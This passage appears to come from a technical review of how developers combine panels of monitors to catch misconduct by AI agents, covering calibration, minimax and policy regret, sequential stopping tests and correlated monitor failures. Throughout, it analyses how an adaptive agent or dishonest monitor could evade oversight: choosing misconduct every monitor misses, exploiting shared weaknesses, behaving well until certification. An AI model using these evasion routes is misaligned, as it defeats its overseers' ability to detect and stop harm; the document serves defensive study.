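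However, the corrected figures probably overstate how well the correction works. In one test on JudgeBench, it raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, although it used only the combined probability and no new information about the questions. This could happen if the data recorded each verdict as right or wrong, so that the correct label was the same for every pair and the curve learned to predict it. The comparison of 75 labels with 300 would then measure how quickly the curve learned that label. The uncorrected results do not have this problem, and they favour the top five. On JudgeBench, the full panel's loss was higher than the 0.69 from always answering 0.50, presumably because treating so many related judges as independent made the result overconfident.

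*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) avoids the labelling problem by including each pair of answers in both orders. With seven judges, log loss was 0.101 on RewardBench and 0.557 on LLMBar, a harder set where Li reports about 0.01.

They compared simple combinations, such as weighted votes and logistic regression, with a table that estimates a separate probability for every pattern of verdicts. A table can represent any interaction between judges, such as a pair that is reliable only when a third disagrees, but it needs labels for every pattern. The simple methods had lower squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 11 of those 16. On LLMBar, with 300 labels for fitting, the errors were 0.183 for the simple methods and 0.204 for the table.

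The table does help when the judges' verdicts interact strongly and there are enough labels. In one artificial dataset, the right answer depended on six judges' verdicts jointly. With 16 labels, 77% of new cases had a pattern of verdicts that no labeled case had, and the table's error was 0.224. Once the labels covered every pattern, the error fell to 0.061.

How much labels improved on equal weights depended on the questions. On LLMBar, an equal-weight average had an error of 0.245 even after calibration, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.50. Logistic regression on the individual verdicts reached 0.181. Weights estimated from agreement alone, then calibrated with labels, had an error of 0.238, so using labels to weight the individual judges was valuable on LLMBar. On RewardBench, the calibrated equal-weight average had an error of 0.022 and logistic regression had 0.021.

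This study used more labels than its smallest budgets suggest. The "20-label" test on LLMBar used another 100 labels to order the judges and 100 to choose among the methods. Zhu and colleagues suggest using about half of all labels for fitting and a quarter for each of the other two tasks. A developer with 52 labels would then have 26 for fitting, fewer than the 32 possible patterns of five yes-or-no verdicts, so a simple weighted combination is safer.

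Both studies also use questions where the judges' errors are common enough to measure with a few hundred labels. If misconduct is one action in 1,000, a random sample of 300 actions has a 74% chance of containing none. A developer with so few audits needs to choose most of them from suspicious actions and record the probability of choosing each one.

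## What the guarantees promise when the agent adapts

The calculations so far took the agent's actions and the monitors' scores as given. An adaptive adversary, which chooses its conduct in response to the developer's rule or to past results, can influence both. How much protection remains depends on the exact terms of the minimax guarantee. The guarantee applies when at least one monitor's score for an action is the true probability that the action is misconduct. The minimax mixture's expected log loss then exceeds that monitor's by at most C, the capacity of the panel's scores for that action, and no other reported probability has a lower limit.

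### Zero regret can mean a large loss

The guarantee compares the developer with the best monitor on the panel, however bad that monitor is. Suppose all five monitors give a score of 0.02 to an action that is misconduct. The mixture is also 0.02, so the regret is zero, but the log loss is 3.9 nats. If E had instead scored the action at 0.90, the developer would have reported 0.436, with a log loss of 0.83 and a regret of 0.73. The developer's log loss is much lower in the second case, although its regret is higher.

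An agent that wants to avoid detection will look for actions that all the monitors give similar, low scores. C is then close to zero, so the guarantee is strictest for misconduct that the whole panel misses. The last column of the cost table is an example of this case, and every option there had the same loss.

### New kinds of misconduct

The guarantee also assumes that one of the scores is right. For attacks that no detector was built to recognise, a developer can use the bound on error rates from Granese and colleagues described earlier. This bound adds two terms to the error rate on known attacks. The first, d, is the distance between the old and new misconduct, defined as twice the largest difference in probability for any set of actions. The second allows for changes in what counts as misconduct.

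The bound comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which studies classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another, such as a spam filter passed on to a new user. In the proof, applying the new labels to the old actions raises the error rate by at most the average disagreement between the old and new labels. Replacing the old actions with the new ones then raises it by at most d.

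A developer can't compute d before the new misconduct has happened, and even a sample of that misconduct would not be enough. Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate d accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of long transcripts will share no transcripts, even if both come from the same agent behaving in the same way. The set of transcripts in the first sample then has a measured probability of 1 in that sample and 0 in the second, so the estimate of d is 2, its largest possible value.

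Their solution considers only sets that some rule in a limited class could pick out. A developer can estimate this narrower distance by training a classifier to tell old actions from new ones, which takes unlabelled samples of both. But the bound then has two more terms. One is the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class has on the old and new data, which nobody can know without labels for the new data. The other allows for sampling error. For rules that weight five scores and apply a threshold, this term is 1.23 with 1,000 old and 1,000 new actions, so the bound is uninformative. With 100,000 of each it is 0.155, still far more than the share of actions that are misconduct.

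Ben-David and colleagues' original bound is also less informative when misconduct is rare, because it compares whole streams of actions, including innocent ones. If one action in 1,000 is misconduct and the innocent actions stay the same, d is at most 0.002 even when every act of misconduct is of a new kind. Missing all the misconduct would add only 0.001 to the overall error rate, so a developer could prove that the error rate has hardly changed and still have monitors that catch no misconduct.

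### Monitors that choose their scores

The mixture formula assumes each score is the monitor's honest estimate. A dishonest monitor that knows the formula and can predict the other scores can work out which score will produce a given result. If there are two monitors and the honest one reports 0.90, the other can choose its score to set the mixture anywhere between 0.41 and 0.96. If the honest monitor reports 0.02, the range is 0.007 to 0.525.

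At an alarm threshold of 0.50, the dishonest monitor therefore decides both cases alone. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 prevents it from suppressing an alarm when the honest monitor reports about 0.71 or more, but the dishonest monitor can still raise any number of false alarms. A developer who worries more about missed misconduct than wasted reviews has a reason to set the threshold well below 0.50.

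The guarantee still holds under this kind of manipulation, provided that one monitor reports the true probability. The capacity for a yes-or-no verdict is at most 0.69 whatever the scores are, so the other monitors can't raise the regret above that. But a developer who ignored all the monitors and always reported 0.50 would have the same limit on regret. If the dishonest monitor was the only one that could recognise the misconduct, the guarantee no longer applies, as with the corrupted members discussed earlier.

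### Who moves first

In the game used to prove the guarantee, the opponent chooses only which monitor is right, whereas a real agent chooses its actions. The result depends on what the agent knows when it chooses them.

Suppose the developer can run only one of two monitors on each action, and the agent can commit two kinds of misconduct. Monitor A catches the first kind 90% of the time and the second 20%. Monitor B catches the first kind 10% of the time and the second 80%. If the agent knows the developer always runs A, it chooses the second kind, and the detection rate is 20%. If it knows the developer always runs B, it chooses the first kind, and the detection rate is 10%.

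The developer can do better by choosing at random. Let x be the probability of running A. The detection rate is 0.1 + 0.8x for the first kind and 0.8 − 0.6x for the second. Both rates are 0.5 at x = 0.5, and any other x lowers one of them. Running A with probability 0.5 therefore guarantees a 50% detection rate whichever kind the agent chooses. The agent can hold the developer to 50% by choosing the first kind with probability 3/7, so neither side can do better.

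| What each side knows | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| The agent knows that the developer always runs A | 20% |
| The agent sees the result of each random draw before it acts | 15% |
| The agent knows the odds but not the result | 50% |
| The developer sees the kind of misconduct before choosing a monitor | 80% |

The guarantee holds even if the agent knows the probability of each monitor being run, as long as it doesn't learn which one is running. If it does learn this, randomising is worse than always running A, because the agent picks whichever kind of attack the running monitor tends to miss.

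Now add a third kind of misconduct that each monitor catches only 5% of the time. The agent can always choose it, so the value of the game falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and randomising between the monitors cannot raise it. If the developer can afford to run both monitors on every action and flags whatever either flags, it catches at least 90% of the first kind and 80% of the second, but still at most 10% of the third.

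An agent with a particular aim may gain little from the third kind of misconduct, though. If the first two kinds each do harm of 1 and the third does harm of h, an agent that maximises undetected harm expects 0.5 from either of the first two and 0.95h from the third. It prefers the third only if h is above about 0.53. A developer could accept some misconduct that no monitor catches if it had good grounds to think the harm was small.

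Once the third kind is on the list, worst-case detection is 5% for every x, so it no longer helps the developer choose. Minimax regret still gives an answer because the third kind adds no regret. Running A instead of the better monitor loses 0.6 in detection on the second kind, and running B loses 0.8 on the first, so the largest expected shortfall is smallest, at 0.34, when A runs four times in seven. Detection is then 56% on the first kind and 46% on the second. If the agent avoids the third kind, the worst case is 46%, slightly below the 50% from equal randomisation.

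Solving either version requires the detection rates for each kind of misconduct, which a validation set would have supplied. If B actually catches only 30% of the second kind, equal randomisation guarantees a detection rate of only 25% instead of 50%. Without these rates, a developer can still randomise and keep the draw secret, but can't say what detection rate this guarantees.

### Regret against an agent that reacts

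Over many actions, an agent can also respond to the developer's earlier choices. The regret bounds for audited actions still hold, but a developer may misread them. The bounds compare the developer's loss with the loss from one fixed monitor on the actions the agent actually took. If the developer had relied on that monitor all along, the agent might have taken different actions.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make the difference precise. Let f_t be the loss on action t, which may depend on every choice the developer has made so far, x₁ to x_t. Ordinary regret against a fixed choice y is the expected value of

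Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y).

The second sum is the loss in an impossible situation, where the agent reacts to the developer's real choices while the developer secretly uses y. Policy regret replaces it with the loss the developer would have had by really using y throughout:

Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y).

Suppose that the day after the developer relies on monitor A, an agent behaves well, and the day after the developer relies on B, it commits misconduct that neither monitor catches. A developer who relies on B for 1,000 days misses misconduct on 999 of them. The developer's ordinary regret is zero, because A would have missed the same misconduct. The policy regret is 999, because relying on A throughout would have prevented all of it. Arora and colleagues remark that an algorithm can reach low ordinary regret by making its competitors look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated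 Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

Low policy regret would be more useful, but no algorithm can guarantee it against every agent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an agent that reacts only to the developer's first choice. Any algorithm for choosing between two monitors must choose one of them first with a probability of at least one half. If the developer starts with that monitor, every later action has a loss of 1 whatever the developer does, and otherwise every later action has a loss of 0. The ordinary regret is zero because no later choice affects the loss. But a developer who always used the other monitor would have no loss, so the expected policy regret is at least half the number of later actions.

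The proof depends on an agent that never forgets. A guarantee is possible if the agent reacts only to the developer's last m choices. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same assumption and explains that once the developer has kept to one policy for m rounds, the agent responds as if the developer had always used that policy.

Arora and colleagues use this to convert an ordinary learning algorithm into one with low policy regret. The developer stays with one monitor for a block of τ actions, with τ larger than m, and treats the average loss over the block as the result of a single round. Only the first m actions in each block show a reaction to earlier choices. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret over T actions is at most

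τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the second term, because the developer switches monitors less often, but they leave fewer rounds to learn from. For a standard algorithm that receives only the loss of the monitor in use, the best choice of τ gives a bound that grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. With ten monitors, a million audited actions and an agent that remembers ten choices, the bound is still large, at about 222,000 extra errors.

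*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), a paper on compliance monitoring, limits how often the adversary can adapt instead of limiting its memory. It repeats that low policy regret is generally impossible without some such restriction. The adversary must wait for a set period before adapting again. Its behavior is effectively fixed during that period, so the usual analysis of exponential weights applies.

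For AI agents, the assumption of a short memory is easier to defend if nothing the agent reads reveals which monitor the developer relied on, because the agent then can't react to that choice. But the agent can see which of its actions were blocked. If it keeps notes across sessions, or if developers train a successor on its transcripts, that information may still affect behavior much more than ten actions later.

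### Testing one alternative or many

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that testing an agent before deployment, however thoroughly, is not enough by itself to show that it is safe. Suppose a developer observes a system for a while, certifies it if the results are good, and then stops checking. If the adversary leaves the system's behaviour unchanged until certification, the test data have the same distribution as a harmless system's, so the system passes just as often.

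Let v be the rate of harmful events when the adversary is active and p the normal rate. If certification allows H unchecked tasks, the expected number of extra harmful events is H(v − p) times the probability that a harmless system passes. With 100 tasks, rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and a 95% pass rate, the expected number is 76. A stricter test lowers this number only if it also fails more harmless systems. The theorem assumes that the adversary can tell when certification has happened and can still act afterwards, so a developer can avoid this result by continuing to check or by removing the adversary's means to act.

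Singh then analyses a developer who keeps checking and permanently stops the system when the evidence against it is strong enough. Let p₀ be a reference rate of harmful events, at least as high as the normal rate, and let K be the number of events in the first t tasks. The likelihood ratio for a higher rate r is

L(r) = (r/p₀)^K × ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K).

One version of the test uses a single event rate r. The other, a mixture test, averages L(r) over H possible event rates, evenly spaced between p₀ and 1. In both versions, the developer stops the system when the result reaches 1/α. The argument for e-values extends to a running total, so a harmless system has a probability of at most α of being stopped over the whole deployment.

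The single-rate test can miss an adversary that keeps the event rate only moderately above the reference. In Singh's first example, p₀ is 0.225, r is 0.88 and α is 0.05. Each event adds 1.36 to ln L(r), and each task without an event subtracts 1.87, so the evidence grows on average only if events occur on more than 58% of tasks. An adversary that keeps the rate between 22.5% and 58% does more harm than the reference allows, while the evidence against it tends to shrink. The excess harm can therefore grow in proportion to the number of tasks, even if the adversary never observes the test.

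The table shows the largest expected excess over the reference rate in 100 tasks, against the best possible adversary.

| Reference rate | Test for a single rate | Mixture test | Proved limit for the mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 35.2 | 13.7 | 21.6 |
| 0.450 | 24.4 | 14.5 | 20.9 |

Doubling the first example to 200 tasks raises the mixture test's figure to about 20. The single-rate test's would roughly double, to about 70.

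The mixture test works because one of its H rates is always close to the rate the adversary has actually produced. If the developer has not yet stopped the system, the average is below 1/α, so each individual L(r) is below H/α. Taking the r nearest to the observed rate p̂ gives

t × D(p̂||p₀) < ln(H/α) + ε, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)

and allows for the gaps between the H rates. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least 2(p̂ − p₀)². Rearranging, and adding one for the event that triggers the stop, limits the excess to

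√(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1.

Singh treats observed rates very close to p₀ or to 1 separately, and the proof requires at least eight tasks. The limit holds for every possible sequence of events, so it holds even if the adversary knows the rule or watches the running total. The ln H inside the square root comes from not knowing the adversary's rate, much as the ln K in the bound for exponential weights comes from not knowing which of K monitors is best.

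Singh also ran the tests on a simulated banking agent, against an adversary that knew the exact rule and saw the current total. In 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, the average number of security violations fell from 12.0 without a test to 4.7 with the single-rate test and 3.8 with the mixture test. Neither test stopped any of the 48 deployments in which the adversary was inactive. Part of the reduction in violations came from the agent doing less work, since under the mixture test it completed about 12 tasks on average instead of 24. Violations per task fell only from 0.50 to 0.31.

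A developer without a validation set can't apply this result directly, because the test requires a trustworthy record of which tasks ended in a harmful event. If the developer counts the panel's alarms instead, the test limits only the excess of alarms, and the count omits misconduct that no monitor flags. Setting the reference rate p₀ too high also weakens the guarantee. If p₀ is 0.225 and the normal rate is 0.10, the adversary can add up to 12.5 events per 100 tasks before any count as excess. The proved limit is also loose for rare events. At a reference rate of 0.1%, ten events are expected over 10,000 actions, but the limit allows about 1,145 excess events.

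Mixing is not always the best way to handle an unknown alternative. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents' internal activations to detect collusion within an unknown subgroup. They compared taking the largest likelihood ratio over all possible subgroups, averaging the ratios, and simpler rules, and found that no method was best on every task. They also point out that no known test for this problem is the most powerful for every subgroup, and they doubt that one exists. A developer choosing between the highest score and the mean score from a panel of monitors faces the same uncertainty.

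Rose and colleagues also cite a finding that when colluding agents knew they were being monitored, detectors still ranked most collusive runs above innocent ones, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply. AUROC would hardly show this drop, so a developer who tests a panel against agents that know about it should measure the detection rate at the threshold planned for deployment.

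### Whether redundancy raises the cost of evasion

A common argument for running several monitors is that an opponent then has to defeat them all. Granese and colleagues make this argument about attackers who also target the detectors. They say that attacking many detectors at once, several of which may be effective against the same attack, could take prohibitive resources. The attacker would need access to every detector and up-to-date knowledge of the panel, because the defender can always add another. They leave estimating those resources to future work.

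The argument is strong if the monitors fail independently. If each attempt at misconduct has a 20% chance of getting past any one monitor, its chance of getting past all five is 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125, so nearly every attempt sets off at least one alarm. The rule for combining the monitors also matters, because under a majority vote the agent only has to get past three of the five, which happens about once in 17 attempts.

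The reply is that shared weaknesses make the panel easier to evade again. Suppose half of each monitor's misses come from one weakness that all five share. One attempt in ten then gets past the whole panel, and adding a sixth monitor with the same weakness changes almost nothing. An agent that learns from its failures has to find such a weakness only once. The correlated errors in panels of language models make this reply hard to dismiss. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that single inputs could fool several monitors at once, mainly where the monitors shared a source of evidence or a susceptibility.

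Zanolini also gives a necessary condition for redundancy to work. A panel of monitors must approve an agent's action, such as a payment, before it goes ahead. A rule for combining their verdicts is safe if it never lets a bad action through, and live if it never blocks a good one. An opponent can fool some sets of monitors into approving a bad action, and some sets into rejecting a good one. A rule can be both safe and live only if no set of the first kind and set of the second kind together make up the whole panel. If two such sets did, the same verdicts could come from a bad action or a good one, and the rule would have to treat both alike.

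The panel that scored the posted script may well fail this condition. If A, B, C and D can all miss the same leak, and E can raise a false alarm on a harmless post, those two sets cover all five monitors. No formula for combining yes-or-no verdicts could then catch every leak and never block a harmless action. Adding more monitors like A wouldn't help, because they would join the first set.

A monitor that fails for different reasons could help. In Zanolini's tests on payment approvals, four small language models each checked three independent records separately, which made a panel of twelve monitors. A rule that required approvals from readers of at least two records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that simply counted approvals was equally safe but blocked 7.4%. The panel didn't meet the condition for every attack that Zanolini measured until it included an ordinary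 program that compares the payment details with the company's own records. Text can't persuade such a program, although a forged record would still mislead it.

These results carry over only to actions that somebody can check against independent records. A developer can compare a payment with an invoice and a supplier's account, but may have no independent record of whether a script is confidential.
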